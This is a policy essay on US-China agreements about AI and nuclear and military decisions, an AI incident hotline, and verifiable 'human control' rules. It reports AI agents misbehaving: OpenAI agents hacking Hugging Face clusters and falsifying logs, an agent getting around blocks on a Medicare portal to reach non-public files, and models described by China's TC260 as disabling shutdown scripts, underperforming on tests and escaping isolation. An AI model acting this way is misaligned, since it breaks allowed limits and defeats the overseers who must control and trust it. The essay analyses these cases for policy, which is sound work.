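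In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether China's position had changed since Seoul. He said only that the two sides had no agreement at Woodside and now had one. He also admitted that Trump's team had given no assurance that it would carry out the agreement.

### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

The evidence for the second agreement is much weaker. Bessent described it to the television channel CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after the presidents met. In the course of one interview he gave three versions of it, which Frudd quotes:

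1. Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
2. AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
3. "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The first version is sweeping, since even a choice to fire at a single truck is a military decision. The second covers only major actions. The third is narrower still, because it applies only to the launch of an operation and would let AI run it once a person had started it. Bessent may have thought all three meant the same thing, but a military lawyer would distinguish between them.

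China's readout includes only Xi's general wish for human control of AI and does not mention military decisions. No joint text exists, and the White House did not respond when the Epoch Times asked for more detail. The safest reading is that the presidents discussed the subject and the American side believed they had agreed.

Trump and Xi could have put an agreement in writing, because on the same day they joined the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in issuing a separate declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The three governments published nearly identical versions (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*), which differed mainly in the order in which they listed the countries.

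The declaration does not mention AI, though it would have been a natural place to repeat the Lima principle and bring in Russia. It promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gives no date. Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Even so, other governments can quote it back to all three leaders, which they can't do with a remark in a television interview.

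### Early warning and the leader's ten minutes

Suppose a country uses AI to analyse data from satellites and radars that watch for missile launches. The software reports an attack, and an aide brings the president the report with a list of possible responses. The president then decides alone. This arrangement satisfies the Lima sentence and all three of Bessent's versions.

The danger remains because the president has so little time. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. Detecting the launch, checking the warning and transmitting an order take up much of that time, so a leader who wants to respond before the missiles land may have ten minutes or less to decide. Faster analysis could give the leader more time. But it could also leave less time to think if commanders came to expect an immediate answer, or if the software replaced the analysts who would have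 raised doubts.

Even a very accurate system would be hard to interpret. Imagine one that detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. (All the numbers here are invented.) If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, then

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 1%

About 99 in 100 alarms would therefore be false. If a crisis raised the daily chance of an attack to one in a thousand, the same alarm would be right about 91% of the time. The leader's decision depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm, which the satellites cannot determine.

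In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, but his scepticism mattered at an earlier stage, when the warning was being assessed, and the Lima sentence does not require a human there.

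American policy is better on this point. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep humans involved in actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. If China agreed to add "informing" to the shared principle, it would begin to cover early warning.

### Target lists approved in seconds

The second case is already close to practice. Israel's military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). That figure does not show how carefully people checked each target, but it suggests how many they may have to check.

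An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name or building can approve 180 an hour. If the software is right nine times in ten, about 18 of those 180 will be mistakes. To find them, the officer would need information that the software lacked or misread, and 20 seconds is rarely long enough to look for it. This process satisfies even Bessent's broadest version because a human is involved in every strike, but in practice the software chooses the targets.

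Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions must stay in human hands. He also said that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. That goal gives the PLA a reason to keep human review short.

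Targeting software could lead to extreme harm in a war between the United States and China, because some radars and communications centres may serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If software put one on a list of ordinary targets and an officer approved it in seconds, the other side might think that an attack on its nuclear forces had begun. No one would have decided to use nuclear weapons, so the Lima principle would not apply until the other side was considering its response.

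Armies could improve such checks without giving up the software. They could set a minimum review time for sensitive targets and show the officer the original images along with the recommendation. They could slip known mistakes into training lists and count how many the officers catch, which would help show whether an officer who approves everything has excellent software or has stopped checking.

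### A swarm released by one order

In the third case, a commander orders several hundred drones into an area to destroy air defence vehicles. Over the next few hours, the drones find, choose and attack the vehicles on their own. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the operator of such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Many drones in Ukraine are less autonomous, with AI taking control for roughly the last 500 metres of an attack.

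The operation satisfies the third of Bessent's versions, because a person launched it. It appears to breach the first, since the drones make hundreds of decisions to attack without any human involvement. Whether it breaches the second depends on whether a few hundred drones count as a "major" action and whether one order at the start makes them less than autonomous.

The commander's order can also go out of date while the drones are still flying, for example if civilians move into the area or the governments agree to a ceasefire. If the other side has its own swarm, the two could react to each other faster than either commander can follow. Strict limits on area, time and type of target would reduce the danger, as would a reliable way to call the drones back. But a recall order needs a radio link, and armies want drones that can act alone partly because an enemy can jam that link.

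Human control of weapons doesn't guarantee restraint. Drone strikes caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties that the UN counted in Sudan in the first half of 2026, and some of the strikes used semi-autonomous drones. A rule on human control can prevent some accidents and make it easier to hold someone responsible, but it will not stop a commander who intends to kill civilians.

### American and Chinese rules on autonomous weapons

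The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The armed services need approval from senior officials before developing most new autonomous weapons, and again before fielding them.

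The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and "appropriate" can mean different things for different weapons. Officials could approve the swarm if they thought its commander understood how the drones would behave and had set suitable limits. The directive is an internal policy, so a later administration can rewrite it. In September 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly has introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgment, but Congress has not passed either.

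The nuclear rule has a slightly firmer basis because Congress included a statement of policy on human control of nuclear weapons in the defence act for 2025. A president could not simply withdraw that statement, as they could a memorandum, though such statements leave much open to interpretation.

In a 2022 paper for the UN talks in Geneva, China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" types. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as it stays under human control and people can suspend it at any time.

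If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, almost no weapon qualifies. Few generals would want a weapon they could not stop and that might attack their own troops. China would probably accept the swarm if it had a working recall signal, even if nobody approved the individual targets. China has supported a ban on unacceptable weapons, but a treaty based on this definition would leave most military programmes untouched.

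The two policies are therefore closer in practice than in form. American officials judge whether commanders have enough control over a weapon, while the Chinese definition depends mainly on the weapon's features, but either approach could allow all three cases. Beijing's diplomatic proposals are known, but it has not published an internal rule comparable to the American directive, so outsiders don't know what its officers are required to do.

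### Votes and signatures

The two governments' record at the UN and at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) shows no steady movement towards agreement.

| Forum | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM summit, The Hague, February 2023 | General call for responsible military use of AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN General Assembly, December 2023 | Resolution on autonomous weapons | Voted for | Abstained |
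| REAIM summit, Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint that includes human control of nuclear weapons | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| REAIM summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | Declaration on military AI | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN weapons convention, Geneva, November 2026 | Two more years of work on rules for autonomous weapons | Accepted; opposed a binding mandate | Accepted |

All the summit texts were non-binding. About 60 of the 100 countries present adopted the Seoul blueprint, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). China refused, but the Lima statement two months later suggests that Beijing objected more to the forum or the exact wording than to human control itself.

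The United States has moved the other way. It endorsed the summit texts and voted for the 2023 resolution under Biden, but under Trump it voted against a later UN resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2025 and did not join the declaration in A Coruña. By then, neither of the two leading AI powers would sign a multilateral text that dozens of smaller countries had accepted.

The latest Geneva conference ended early on 21 November 2026, hours after Bessent's interview. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that about 100 states wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so a single country can block them.

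The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to act on a call for negotiations that 163 countries had backed in a UN committee the month before. The experts had already agreed on some elements of a possible text. American and Chinese officials could start from those elements if they wanted to define human control, though Trump might prefer to work with Xi alone.

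### A cheap promise and its uses

Critics of the Lima statement usually say that it committed the two governments only to refrain from something neither was planning to do. Sullivan came close to conceding this. He told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, and he later called the agreement "relatively low hanging fruit" in a PBS interview, *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026).

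The promise also can't be checked at present. A foreign inspector would need to see the software and procedures inside a nuclear command system, which are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. Even if a government allowed one inspection, its engineers could change the software afterward.

Sullivan replied that the two sides had to "start somewhere". They had never agreed on anything about AI and nuclear weapons before, and now officials have an agreed sentence to build on. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed using it as the basis for an official dialogue on military AI. Some people in the AI industry advised the Trump administration to seek similarly narrow deals rather than one sweeping agreement.

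The Lima statement could also serve as a reference point inside a military. If a contractor offers a system that would answer an attack automatically, an officer who dislikes the idea can object that the president has already ruled it out. This is plausible, but no public evidence shows that the statement has changed a weapons programme or a war plan in either country.

The Lima statement's effect on later diplomacy is also uncertain. It did not end the freeze in AI safety talks, which lasted until 2026. Bessent's description of Shenzhen sounds like an extension of Lima, but he did not present it as one, and Trump may have reached the idea independently. It is still encouraging that a new American administration arrived at a similar principle.

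The Lima promise is fairly believable even without inspections, because neither Trump nor Xi would want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without him. The same self-interest does not protect a promise about targeting or drone swarms. An army that removes the human check may strike first, and each side will suspect the other of removing it. A promise about "major military actions" therefore needs precise terms and some form of checking, neither of which it has so far, much more than the Lima promise does.

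## How an incident channel would work

The planned incident channel would commit the two governments to much less than a promise about military decisions would, so even opponents of limits on AI can support it. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns Washington against any enforceable limit on American companies but accepts crisis-management channels. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, similarly supported dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

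For a warning to get through, a developer has to notice the accident and report it to its own government. An official then decides whether it is serious enough to pass on and, if so, sends a message to the other government. That government has to confirm that the message is genuine and reply, and later both sides need to work out what happened. So far the governments have announced only the middle of this sequence, a direct line for serious incidents. The staffing, threshold and follow-up were still open on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

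### How long the news took in 2026

The main part of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator rights over several of Hugging Face's computing clusters. OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that the agents were its own.

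Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI, a customer, then asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert, and the next day the company asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same attack, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI publicly claimed responsibility on 21 July.

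Suppose the victim had been a Chinese company, and Beijing had asked Washington about the attack on 17 July. American officials would have asked the AI companies, and OpenAI would have said in good faith that it knew of no involvement. Washington's denial would have been honest but wrong, and a correction three days later would have made it look like a lie. Officials on such a channel need to be able to answer "we don't know yet".

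News of the Australian intrusion took even longer to arrive. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when it was repeatedly blocked by a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It got around the blocks and reached files that were not public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. The company discovered the intrusion in mid-August, when the Hugging Face attack led it to review earlier training and tests. It emailed the Australian agency on 10 September.

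Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on press reports and OpenAI's account, explains part of the delay. OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, and now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI's email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, told Australia's signals intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

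| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The agents act | From 8 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learns that its own agents did it | 20 July, after 12 days | Mid-August, after about 8 weeks |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July, the same day | 10 September, nearly 4 weeks later |

A hotline between governments can save time only once one of them has something to report. In the Medicare case, nobody at OpenAI knew of the intrusion for about eight weeks, and the company then waited nearly four more to tell Australia. If OpenAI had told the US government the same day, even an instant message between governments would have arrived 84 days after the intrusion.

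OpenAI has since published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. It puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Delaying publication can make sense because it gives the victim time to fix the security flaw. But that is a poor reason to delay a private warning to a government that might mistake the intrusion for an attack.

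### What companies must report at home

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days after discovering it, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The definition covers only harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries that follow a loss of control or a theft of weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring. Neither of the 2026 accidents is known to have injured anyone. The falsified logs might bring the Hugging Face attack under the deception clause, but a lawyer could argue that the attack happened during a test. The Medicare intrusion probably did not count. If it had, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by about the end of August.

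New York's RAISE Act will allow only 72 hours to report an incident when it takes effect in January 2027. Both it and California's law send the report to a state office, which has no channel to Beijing. California may pass a report on to the federal government but does not have to. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) made the case for a channel when a presidential order still required AI companies to notify the federal government about some of their activities. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and Congress has not passed a general duty to report AI accidents.

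China's deadlines are much shorter. Under rules in force since November 2025, most companies have four hours to report a fairly serious cyber incident to the provincial authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. If they don't yet know the cause, they must report what they know and fill in the rest later. But these rules seem to apply mostly to organisations whose own networks are harmed, so a Chinese laboratory whose AI agent broke into an American hospital might not have to report it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends dedicated channels between frontier developers and the authorities, which suggests that such channels were not yet fully in place.

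The victim's government is therefore likely to hear first. Beijing could learn of an attack on a Chinese hospital within hours, while the American company responsible might need days to recognise that its own agent was involved and then have another two weeks to report the attack to California. The first message might well be a question from Beijing, so the channel has to carry questions as well as alerts.

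No reporting duty on developers can fully cover China's open-weight models, because a developer cannot see what other people's copies do. Beijing could therefore honestly report fewer accidents than Washington, and American officials might suspect it of hiding some.

### Which accidents would count

Triolo, one of the experts who spoke to VOA, thought a likely trigger for the channel was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan, another of the experts, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. The Medicare intrusion would have met Triolo's test but not Chan's.

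Triolo's test is easy to apply, but it could produce so many alerts that officials stop reading them. Chan's would produce fewer, but in the first hours nobody may know how much harm an intrusion will do. It would also miss an agent that moves through a military network without causing harm, which might be the most dangerous case. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* suggests that alerts could cover such events, along with rogue systems that either side detects anywhere in the world.

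*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites older systems that faced a similar problem, including the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents and the European Union's rules for banks and other financial firms. The convention requires a state to warn other countries if a radioactive release may cross its borders and endanger their people. Under the EU rules, a bank judges a computer failure by factors such as the number of clients affected, how long it lasts and what it costs. If the failure is major, the bank must send a first notice within four hours and the details later. OpenAI, by contrast, withheld its first notice to Australia until it had the details.

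A workable rule for AI might combine these ideas. A government would send an alert if an AI system had entered, or was likely to enter, the other country's networks, and if either the harm was already serious or those networks belonged to the armed forces or critical infrastructure. Other cases could wait for the regular dialogue, as could near misses, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts as incidents because they could have caused harm. Both governments could learn a lot from near misses, but these don't need an urgent alert.

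Someone would have to be on duty at all hours to apply the rule. Triolo thinks each side would need dedicated technical staff, either in its existing safety institutions or in a new regulator. In the US, the federal testing center still lacks a permanent head, and Trump has recently replaced the White House's cyber director because of growing technology outages, KJZZ reported. The State Department already has a round-the-clock office that exchanges arms control notifications with Moscow, and adding AI engineers to it might be easier than building a new office.

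### What the message would say

The alert below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. In it, an American company's agent has escaped from a test and entered a Chinese hospital's network.

| Field | Example | Who would resist filling it in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sender, time and number | US duty office, 3 March, 08:10 GMT, no. 7 | Probably nobody |
| 2. What happened | An AI agent left a test and entered outside networks; company noticed at 06:40 | The company, if it noticed late |
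| 3. Systems affected | Network addresses of a hospital in Chengdu | Intelligence agencies, if they found the addresses by spying |
| 4. Present state | Company stopped the agent at 07:15; other copies possible | The company, which would be admitting that it may not have full control |
| 5. Origin | Name of company and model, or "unknown" | The company, because of lawsuits or a secret model |
| 6. Intent | No government body ordered this | A government that runs secret cyber operations |
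| 7. Action requested | Block the listed addresses; check logs since 1 March | Both, if the advice gives away a flaw in software |

Field 6 is the most valuable and would be the hardest to agree on. If a government always declares that its accidents were unordered, the other side will suspect an order behind every intrusion that arrives without an alert. Intelligence agencies might therefore prefer that their government never fill in the field. Field 5 is easier to settle because the alert could give the company a code name, and the government could disclose the real name later.

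OpenAI's email to Australia described the incident fairly well. In five paragraphs, it explained how the model had made a server run instructions through the public reporting interface, and it named the affected page and a file. But it arrived late and went to the wrong inbox. Katy Gallagher, the minister for the public service, said the inbox was prone to hoaxes, so staff had some reason to doubt a stranger's message about a runaway AI.

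Governments can guard against impostors with ordinary cryptography. Their diplomats would exchange keys in person, and each duty office would sign its messages so that the other could check who sent them and whether anyone altered them. Text is safer than a phone call because AI can imitate a voice. The receiving office should confirm receipt within minutes and report what it has found within hours. It should also keep its keys and equipment off any network that an escaped agent might reach.

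Neither side has announced arrangements for the follow-up. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing body that would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Its subgroups would include technical officials and people from industry. Companies need to take part because in both of the 2026 accidents OpenAI held the records of what its agents had been told to do. Yet The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists the lack of private-sector involvement among the reasons to doubt that the system will work.

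### Why governments answered some lines and ignored others

Before 1963 Washington and Moscow had no quick way to exchange messages in a crisis. The Soviet ambassador in Washington depended on a telegraph messenger, and Ruhl quotes him recalling that he prayed the young man would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. The hotline that opened in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, was a teleprinter link. Each government wrote in its own language, which gave the other time to translate carefully, and operators sent test messages every hour to detect faults.

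During the Six-Day War of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. An AI alert would likewise explain an alarming event before the other side had to guess what was happening. The hotline worked partly because both leaders feared nuclear war and neither lost face by reading a message.

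The 1971 accidents agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon had to try to make it harmless. Each country also had to report unidentified objects on its warning systems if they could create such a risk, and to announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its territory in the other's direction. The duty to report therefore depended mainly on the risk of war rather than on the physical damage.

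The accidents agreement did not make Moscow open about everything. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public until Swedish instruments detected fallout two days later. But that October, it promptly told Washington about an accident on a nuclear-armed submarine in the Atlantic. The difference may be partly because the agreement covered nuclear weapons, not power stations, but the embarrassment of Chernobyl probably mattered too.

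Ruhl suggests a similar agreement for AI, possibly with advance notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. Such notices would be much harder to get than accident reports, because they would reveal a country's plans to a competitor even when nothing had gone wrong.

The United States and China already have the equipment for crisis calls, including a presidential line dating from 1998 and a defence line from 2008. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing declined the call, though it is often described as unanswered. China's defence ministry later said the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Washington most wants to talk when relations are worst, but Beijing often refuses to talk as a form of protest. Some Chinese strategists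 also fear that a reliable crisis line would encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast.

The defence line reportedly worked in 2020. American officials had learned that the PLA feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, assured his Chinese counterpart that none was coming. The Chinese general had an obvious reason to listen. Wei had less reason to talk three years later, because he could expect mainly awkward questions about the Chinese balloon.

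An alert about an escaped agent would resemble Milley's call, because the sender would be admitting a fault and giving the receiver useful information. A question about an unexplained attack would be more like Austin's call, and Beijing might ignore it. Written messages to a duty office would help a little, because no minister would have to decide whether to pick up the phone, but someone would still have to decide whether to reply.

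Godek and Elmgren take their model from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries hold regular talks on safety at sea and in the air. They argue that the two governments can sustain a dialogue if it is regular, narrow in subject and useful to both sides. At the talks in Hawaii in May 2026, officers reviewed how well their forces had followed agreed rules for encounters, according to The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*. A similar review would suit AI incidents.

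But political disputes can interrupt even narrow talks. China broke these off along with its other military channels after the Pelosi visit in 2022, and they resumed only in April 2024, as Defense News' *US restarts third set of military to military talks with China* (2024) reported. A cybercrime hotline that Obama and Xi agreed on in 2015 did not last either, because the dialogue it belonged to lapsed after 2017. The two governments should therefore agree at the start that neither will suspend the AI channel over another dispute. China might break that promise, but it would at least have to explain why.

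### Leaks, false alerts and cover for an attack

Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. An alert could describe a flaw in software that both countries use, and the receiver's hackers might exploit it before anyone fixed it. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report new flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and American officials worry that state hackers benefit. The sender can usually leave the flaw out and list only the addresses to block. EconoTimes reports that Chan would also begin with technical information that isn't sensitive. But if the agent is using that same flaw to attack a hospital, this approach fails, and the sender would have to choose between keeping the flaw secret and protecting the patients.

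A signature shows who sent an alert, but not whether the alert is true. A government might invent an accident to see how fast the other side reacts and which networks it checks first. The receiver can keep its reply short and look for the listed addresses in its own logs. An honest mistake is harder to guard against. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs, so a company could unknowingly pass on a record that its own agent had forged. The receiver should treat the details of any alert as leads to check.

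A government could also use the channel as cover for a deliberate attack. It could break into a power company's network, blame an escaped agent in an alert, and gain a few hours while the other side held back. No form of alert can rule this out. The defender can limit the damage by blocking the intruder at once, regardless of the alert, and using the extra time only to decide whether to retaliate. A government that claims an accident should also have to stop the agent and answer questions about the company and the test. If the intrusion continued after that government reported that the agent had stopped, the defender would have good reason to doubt the story. Without a channel, the attacker could tell the same lie to the press without having to supply any details.

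## Turning shared concerns into rules that can be checked

An incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. To make accidents and attacks rarer, the two governments would have to agree on what developers must do beforehand, and each would want to know whether the other's developers were doing it. They have shared concerns to start from. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the Chinese readout, Xi told Trump in September that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. But that statement is too general to require developers in either country to change anything.

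### Where the official documents overlap

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024, including government policies, standards and company papers. They read all of them in the original languages. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own companies and public. The team picked out 430 passages and labelled each with the risk or type of rule it dealt with. Two of the researchers separately rated how far the two countries agreed on each subject, then discussed where their ratings differed. The team did not measure how often its readers labelled passages the same way, so another team might rate some subjects a grade higher or lower.

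The two countries agreed strongly on the risks of unreliable systems and of systems that give users too little information about how they work. They agreed less on extreme harms. The researchers rated agreement as moderate on both dangerous capabilities and poor cybersecurity, although they found "quite strong overlap" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. There was also less agreement on remedies. Both countries favored consulting experts and using AI to find security flaws, measures that place few demands on anyone. They agreed moderately on testing, outside audits and licensing, but only weakly on liability and on what companies must disclose.

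The American half of this comparison is now dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, and many of those passages came from Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. Chinese officials have moved closer to the concerns in that order. In 2024 TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a safety standard but dropped the passage from a later draft. The Carnegie Endowment reported that by September 2025 the committee had included the misuse of AI for such weapons in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0.

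TC260 published the current Chinese text, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September, ten days before the Washington summit. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies helped write it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, so it is a good guide to official thinking. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* explains that the framework is not a law, but Chinese regulators can turn its recommendations into national standards and then into rules for each industry.

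The United States has no single equivalent. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 comes closest, but it mainly aims to speed up American AI by removing rules. It also directs federal testers to examine frontier models for national security risks.

| Harm | China | United States | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Framework 2.0 covers misuse of AI to make them | Action Plan: test frontier models; make federally funded laboratories buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders | Chinese testers have treated this partly as forbidden content, while Americans ask how much easier a model makes the weapon |
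| Cyberattack | Framework 3.0 warns of cheaper attacks and of agents that start attacks themselves | Action Plan: test American and foreign models | Each government blames the other country's models |
| Loss of control | Framework 3.0 describes models that refuse to shut down or hide their abilities | Action Plan: fund research on controlling AI; a voluntary federal framework mentions shutdown | China's official text is more detailed |
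| Access by non-state groups | Framework 3.0 warns that people can now order complex attacks in ordinary language | Bessent has named it as a possible subject for the dialogue | China's text is about attackers in general, while Bessent singles out non-state groups |

The difference over biological and chemical weapons could matter in a negotiation. Siddiqui and colleagues report that a Chinese think tank that tests models put hazardous chemicals in the same category as gambling and pornography. A model passes that kind of test if it refuses to answer. An American tester would also want to know what the model can do with its safeguards removed, so two institutes could honestly disagree about the same model.

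The Chinese text's description of loss of control is surprisingly close to that of worried American researchers. TC260 describes models that edited or disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, and others that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. It also describes models that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their scores, much like what happened at Hugging Face. Both governments had already acknowledged the general problem in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes as warning of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

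Chinese and American officials are both alarmed about AI's risks to cybersecurity, and each side blames the other's models. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. Bessent makes a similar complaint about Chinese models. A rule that applied equally to both countries' models would address both complaints, but Chen was calling for stronger defences at home and Bessent for a longer American lead.

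The Chinese list of risks is also much longer. It includes threats to the state's ideology, and it counts foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. If American negotiators accepted the whole framework as an agenda, they would be agreeing to discuss their own chip controls. Choosing a few harms that both sides have already described would be wiser.

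### Rewriting "human control" as a commitment

Xi and TC260 both want AI to always remain under human control, and Bessent has talked about keeping human judgment in command. To check whether this principle is being followed, inspectors would need to know who must do what, which systems are covered, how to test compliance and what happens after a failure. The drafts below add these details one at a time. They are illustrations that neither government has proposed.

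The first addition is an actor: "Each government will ensure that its frontier developers keep their AI systems under human control." This wording leaves out the armed forces, companies that only use AI, and anyone who runs a downloaded model at home. The governments would also have to agree on who counts as a frontier developer. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that American rules cover models capable of posing catastrophic risks, with revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers. Spending is easier to measure than danger, but a Chinese laboratory that spent little could stay below a threshold that all its American rivals exceeded.

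The next draft specifies an action: "Each government will ensure that its frontier developers can stop every AI agent they run." Officials in both countries could accept this fairly easily. The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* explains that the voluntary risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute, lists the ability to shut down or modify a system among its safety approaches. A Chinese policy of May 2026 requires developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents.

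But a stop button is a small part of what people mean by control. The same Chinese policy says users should keep the final decision over what an agent does, but an agent can empty a bank account before anyone stops it. Apollo Research distinguishes three degrees of lost control, which it calls deviation, bounded loss and strict loss. A developer could probably stop an agent that has only deviated, but might be unable to stop one that has copied itself onto other people's computers. The draft also does not say who should be in control. OhmyNews argues that Beijing fears technology escaping the order of state and society, whereas Americans fear it escaping human control.

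A threshold makes the draft more exact: "Developers must be able to stop, within five minutes, every agent built on a model that can carry out a multi-step cyberattack on its own." This excludes weaker models, even though a thousand weak agents working together might do more damage than one strong one. Company practice would also give negotiators little help. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every developer it assessed a score below 25% for how clearly they define the risk they will tolerate. Developers often used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure them. Each government would be tempted to set the threshold just above what its own best model can do.

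The fourth draft adds a test: "A national testing body will order agents to stop in 300 trials before the model's release, and every agent must obey." If an agent disobeys with probability p, the chance that it obeys in all n trials is

(1 − p)^n

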